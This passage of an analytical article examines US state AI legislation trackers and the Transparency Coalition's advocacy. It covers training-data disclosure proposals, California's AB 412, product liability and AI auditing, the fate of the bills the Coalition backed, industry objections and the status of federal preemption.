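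MultiState's figures look almost reversed, with 301 bills on deepfakes and 64 on state governments' use of AI. This is partly because the Florida researchers' public-sector governance category is broader. Only 110 of its 223 bills fall under government use itself, and another 46 are about education. The Florida researchers may also have counted some bills on sexual deepfakes of children under child safety.

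Trackers can disagree even when they start with the same list. The Florida researchers used NCSL's data, but Canada, of NCSL, said the largest group was bills on private use of AI, with about 450, followed by government use. In the Future of Privacy Forum's breakdown of NCSL's bills, health is the largest group, at 13.3%, compared with 12.5% for government use and 10.5% for private-sector use.

Bills and laws also differ in subject. Of the 2025 laws that MultiState counted, 46% concern deepfakes and 15% impose duties only on government. The Coalition's four themes leave out government use, but they describe laws, so this doesn't contradict the Florida finding about bills. Readers of the press release still learn little about government use, on which MultiState counted 22 new laws.

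## What does the Coalition campaign for, and how might that affect the tracker?

The Coalition wants states to make AI developers disclose their training data, be legally liable for harm their products cause, and open their systems to outside auditors. It also wants labels on AI-made content, the first proposal in its policy list, *AI Transparency For the Greater Good*. There, the Coalition argues that business and government leaders have already built safety systems for finance, food, drugs and aviation, and can do the same for AI.

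### Training data

The Coalition's basic proposal on training data is a "data declaration", a standard document describing everything a developer used to train a model. The Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* compares the declaration to a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the risks of a technology service. Companies buying AI systems could demand a declaration even where no law requires one.

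A declaration covers a whole dataset, so it may not tell a photographer whether a particular picture is in it. The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI urges adoption of ‘Do Not Train’ data and Training Data Request* proposes two further tools that would work in sequence:

1. The owner of some material sends the developer a Training Data Verification Request (TDVR), asking whether the training data includes it. Anyone who owns all or part of a copyrighted digital work could do this, and so could people whose personal information is in the data.
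2. The developer replies within 30 days.
3. If the answer is yes, the owner can send a Training Data Deletion Request (TDDR).
4. The developer again replies within 30 days, but removes the material only when it next updates the model.

The Coalition acknowledges that a trained model can't "unlearn" its data, so the last step has to wait. It argues that updates are a good opportunity to honour requests, since they involve processing the training data again. That is true if the developer trains a new model from scratch, but an existing model that is adjusted keeps what it has already learned. An opinion article published by IAPP objects more broadly that deleting personal data has no effect on models already trained and may not change what new ones produce.

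The Coalition points to two search engines as evidence that verification is feasible. One, from *The Atlantic*, lets authors look for their books in a dataset called Books3, and the other, from the start-up Spawning, lets artists search the image dataset LAION-5B. Both search datasets that outsiders have been able to examine, so they don't show how an owner could check a developer's answer about private data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this the enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and any means of ensuring the disclosures are accurate.

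Owners would also have to approach each developer separately. The Coalition therefore prefers a "Do Not Train" label, which owners could use to tell all developers at once not to train on their material, much as websites use a robots.txt file to tell search engines which pages to skip. Spawning runs a registry of such labels, and the AI companies Stability and Hugging Face have agreed to honour it.

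### AB 412, the bill that included the first tool

California's AB 412, the AI Copyright Transparency Act, would have turned a version of the TDVR into law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced it in February 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring described it as one of the first bills to require such a tool and noted the Coalition's campaign for it.

The California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the bill's last amended text, would require a developer to put a request form on its website. Owners would prove their identity and give the registration numbers of their works. Within 30 days, the developer would have to search its training data in good faith for exact or substantially similar copies, allowing for changes such as cropping or a different file format, and send the owner a list of what it found. An owner who received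 no answer could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Each late day would count as a separate violation, but the developer would first get 30 days to correct the violation.

This is narrower than the Coalition's proposal. It covers works registered or indexed with the US Copyright Office and some early sound recordings, but not personal information. It also contains no duty to delete. Jai Jaisimha, the Coalition's co-founder, said in February 2025 that the group would urge Bauer-Kahan to add one.

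Supporters' best argument is that California's existing law, AB 2013, requires only a high-level summary of training data. Owners who want to know whether a specific work was used must therefore sue, which many artists can't afford to do, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

The Assembly passed the bill in May 2025. Bauer-Kahan cancelled a Senate hearing that July and returned to the bill in 2026, when two Senate policy committees approved it, the second by 12 votes to none. It then went to the appropriations committee's suspense file. The committee held it there on 13 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. That ended the bill's chances for the two-year session.

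### Treating AI as a product

Rob Eleveld, the Coalition's other co-founder, argues that product-liability law should apply to generative AI. Under that law, a person injured by a defective product can sue its maker, often without having to prove that the maker was careless. The prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to test the product before selling it. Eleveld told Pluribus News, in a remark the Coalition reprinted in January 2025, that this framework is the reason "we don't worry about the brakes falling out of our cars", and cited 120 years of legal precedent. Supporters believe this approach may work better than traditional regulation.

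The comparison explains the incentive well, but brakes are also safe because federal regulators set performance standards for them, as they do for the aspirin that Eleveld mentions next. Brakes have one function, and engineers can test them for failure. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, and any harm may depend on what the user does afterwards, so a court would have more trouble deciding whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury.

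California's AB 316, which the Coalition backed, takes a small step in this direction by stopping defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. The Coalition also backed SB 813, which originally would have moved in the opposite direction by letting a developer sued for injury cite a private auditor's certificate as a defence. The Coalition described this provision in April 2025 without objecting to it. Its October 2026 summary of the enacted law mentions no such defence.

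### The case for outside auditors

The Coalition argues for independent verification organisations (IVOs) by analogy with financial auditing. In October 2026, Bruce Barcott wrote for the Transparency Coalition that investors can trust the accounts of companies such as Apple because accounting firms stake their reputations on them. To show what can happen to a firm that fails, he cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. He argues that AI developers need similar scrutiny.

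The analogy with financial auditing holds for the basic problem, which is that outsiders can't see inside the company and so rely on someone with access who doesn't work for it. The analogy is weaker on standards. Financial auditors apply detailed rules that public companies must follow, while Barcott says the only generally recognized framework for AI risk is a voluntary one published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety plan could approve a company with a weak plan.

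Arthur Andersen is also an awkward example, because the firm had a reputation to lose and approved Enron's accounts anyway. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. That history supports Virginia's study of licensing more than relying on reputation. Accounts also mostly record what a company has already done, whereas AI auditors may have to judge what a model could do in untested situations.

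### Testimony and backed bills

The Coalition lobbies openly and reports much of this work on its own site. Jaisimha testified in Washington State in January 2025 in support of bills on training data and AI disclosure. The Coalition reported that February that its adviser Steve Wimmer had spoken to New Mexico legislators to support HB 60, a broad bill on high-risk AI.

Most of the documented testimony took place in Sacramento. On 18 March 2025, Jaisimha appeared as an expert witness for AB 412 beside Joely Fisher of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento* (2025). On 22 April, Coalition representatives addressed three Senate committees on three bills, according to the Coalition's *Big Tuesday in Sacramento* (2025). Jaisimha returned on 17 June to support SB 11, on deepfakes, and raised concerns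 about the integrity of court evidence, according to the Coalition's *TCAI’s Jai Jaisimha testifies at California AI Abuse Act hearing in Sacramento* (2025).

On audits, Barcott says Coalition staff advised on the wording of Illinois's bill and testified for the California measures. He doesn't say which words they suggested, so we can't judge from his account how much they influenced the text. The Senate committee's record on AB 412 provides outside confirmation of the group's lobbying, listing "Transparency Coalition.ai" among the bill's supporters.

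The Coalition's April 2025 update is the fullest list of bills it supported. At least five of the 14 became law.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Defence that AI acted autonomously | Law, 2025 |
| Texas TRAIGA | Broad AI rules | Law, 2025, after major cuts |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety at large AI developers | Law, 2025, with amendments |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors | Law, 2026 |
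| California SB 813 | Standards for AI auditors | Law, 2026, in a different form |
| California AB 412 | Copyrighted training data | Died in Senate committee, 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Children's AI products | Vetoed, 2025 |
| New Mexico HB 60 | High-risk AI | No floor vote, 2025 |
| Washington SB 5708 | Addictive online services for children | Stopped in House committee, 2025 |
| California SB 468 | Security of personal data | Did not advance in 2025; later outcome unconfirmed |
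| California SB 11 | Deepfakes | Absent from MultiState's list of new laws |
| New York A6578 | Training data | Apparently still pending in mid-2026 |
| New York A6540 | Provenance labels | Unconfirmed |
| Nebraska LB 504 | Design of online services for children | Unconfirmed |

Five out of 14 is 36%, well above the roughly 12% of all AI bills that became law in 2025. But two of the five passed only in 2026, and the Coalition may have chosen bills that already had good prospects. The figures can't show whether its support helped.

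Several bills also changed a great deal as they moved through the legislatures. In April 2025, the Coalition described New York's RAISE Act as requiring an annual outside audit. Engine, which represents start-ups, later wrote that Illinois went further than New York by making audits mandatory, so New York's requirement was apparently dropped.

An earlier list, from February, included two broad bills besides TRAIGA. HB 60 failed, and Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094, on high-risk AI.

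### The case against these laws

Engine's main complaint is that state laws are inconsistent. A start-up with users in a dozen states can face different duties in each, and it has fewer lawyers than a large company to sort them out. Engine cites Oregon's chatbot law, which lets individuals sue, and a Tennessee law that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI for certain uses, including emotional support. Maine's 2025 chatbot law, by contrast, required only disclosure.

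CCIA, the technology trade group, makes the same case. In its December 2026 announcement, Jones warns that differing definitions and enforcement standards raise costs and create legal uncertainty. Neither the announcement nor Engine's article includes an estimate of those costs.

The Coalition wants states to copy one another's AI laws to reduce inconsistency. In February 2025, it argued that Washington's bills, which closely followed California's laws, would set "a consistent industry standard for all AI developers". Some evidence supports this approach. Engine itself says that California, New York and Illinois now share a template for regulating frontier models, and that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as a way for a few large states to set a de facto national standard. Chatbot laws vary much more between states.

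Critics of AB 412 objected to the idea itself as well as to the cost. Brookings, a think tank, called the bill well intentioned but argued that its requirements were onerous and would undermine innovation nationally, because they would apply to any developer offering a model in California. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said in 2026 that compliance was practically impossible and that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Creative Commons and Public Knowledge also opposed it, so the dispute was not only between artists and industry.

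The Coalition says there are "no technical reasons" why developers can't build the request tools. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, the bill's author said that AB 412 "does not say whether or how models can be trained". That answers the charge that the bill would restrict training, but not the objection that developers couldn't produce the required information.

### Where preemption stands

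Supporters of federal preemption want Congress to replace conflicting state laws with one set of national rules. CCIA calls a consistent national approach "essential". The Coalition argued in February 2025 that states have to act because Congress hasn't. In the article, Barcott still expects auditors to check compliance with state law first and "eventually federal law". The Coalition's argument doesn't settle whether a future federal law should let states set stricter rules.

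Congress has so far done neither. As Engine recounts, a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, as did an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and pressing agencies to withhold some broadband money from states whose rules the administration considers onerous. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, but it can raise the cost to states of keeping them.

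That pressure has had mixed results. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's broad AI Act, and in May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one. Elsewhere, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) judged preemption unlikely in the near term. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general AI law that overrides state laws, and CCIA is still asking for a national approach.

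Existing federal laws can still override state laws on particular subjects. Opponents argued that the Copyright Act would preempt AB 412. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the act's express terms probably did not preempt the bill, because it gave copyright owners information but no new control over their works. The staff were unsure whether a court would find a less direct conflict.

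### Does the advocacy affect the tracker?

The count of laws is the part of the tracker least open to influence, because readers can check each listed law against public records. The Coalition still decides which laws qualify, but its total is about half of MultiState's, so it doesn't appear to be inflating the number to suggest momentum, as a group that wants more regulation might be tempted to do.

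The Coalition's priorities could more easily affect its choice of themes. The press release for the 2025 report describes a mission that begins with protecting children and consumers, and the themes of children and chatbots fit that mission. Government use of AI and employment are not among the themes. The release also highlights AB 316, a bill the Coalition backed, but omits TRAIGA, which it also backed, so the Coalition's support doesn't guarantee that the release will mention a bill.

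The wording of the summaries shows a clearer pattern. The release's phrases on AI therapy and college teaching in Illinois, and on camera watermarks in California, all make the laws sound stricter than they are. This may be entirely because a press release has to be short, but the errors all make states seem to be taking strong action.

The Coalition deliberately gives some bills more attention than others. In early 2025, it was tracking 33 AI bills in California but singled out the five "most promising" in *TCAI's Top Five* (2025), with AB 412 first. (In *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment*, MultiState counted 47 California bills that year.) "Promising" can mean either good or likely to pass, and the Coalition doesn't distinguish between the two. It also called New Mexico's HB 60 one of the most promising bills of 2025, even in the April update that reported its failure.

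### Two summaries of AB 412

The Assembly privacy committee heard AB 412 on 18 March 2025. In a statement that day, CCIA (2025) said that developers would have to "track and disclose all copyrighted materials", which it argued was impossible because copyright arises automatically and no central database exists.

The bill was narrower than that. It covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office, whose online catalogue goes back to 1978, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Developers would have had to document those works and their owners, then either publish the information or answer owners' requests. Amendments had clarified the registration limit only recently, so CCIA may have been describing an earlier version. CCIA's concern about the workload still had some merit, because a catalogue entry identifies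 a work but doesn't include a copy to compare with the training data.

The Coalition's April entry on the bill has no comparable error. It says that AB 412 is meant to increase transparency about copyrighted training material, reports the committee's approval, and discloses that Jaisimha testified. But it leaves out the registration limit, the $1,000 penalties for developers who ignore the bill, and the opposition to it.

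The Coalition also made a small mistake about the Assembly vote. Its *California Assembly approves AI Copyright Transparency Act, bill now moves to Senate* gives the vote as 42–13, but LegiScan records 45–16. The Coalition published its figure on the afternoon of the vote, which may explain the difference.

CCIA's tracking does worse on the first test, because there is little to check. Its *State Legislation* page has a map and says that virtually every state introduced AI legislation in 2025, and its December 2026 announcement gives no total for bills or laws. The announcement covers some of the same subjects as the Coalition, including chatbots, children's safety and digital replicas. But its wording leans the opposite way, with phrases such as "overly broad definitions" and "expansive liability provisions", and it ends with the national approach that CCIA lobbies for. CCIA is more precise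 than Barcott on Illinois's audit law, however, noting that the audits apply only to "certain large frontier AI developers".
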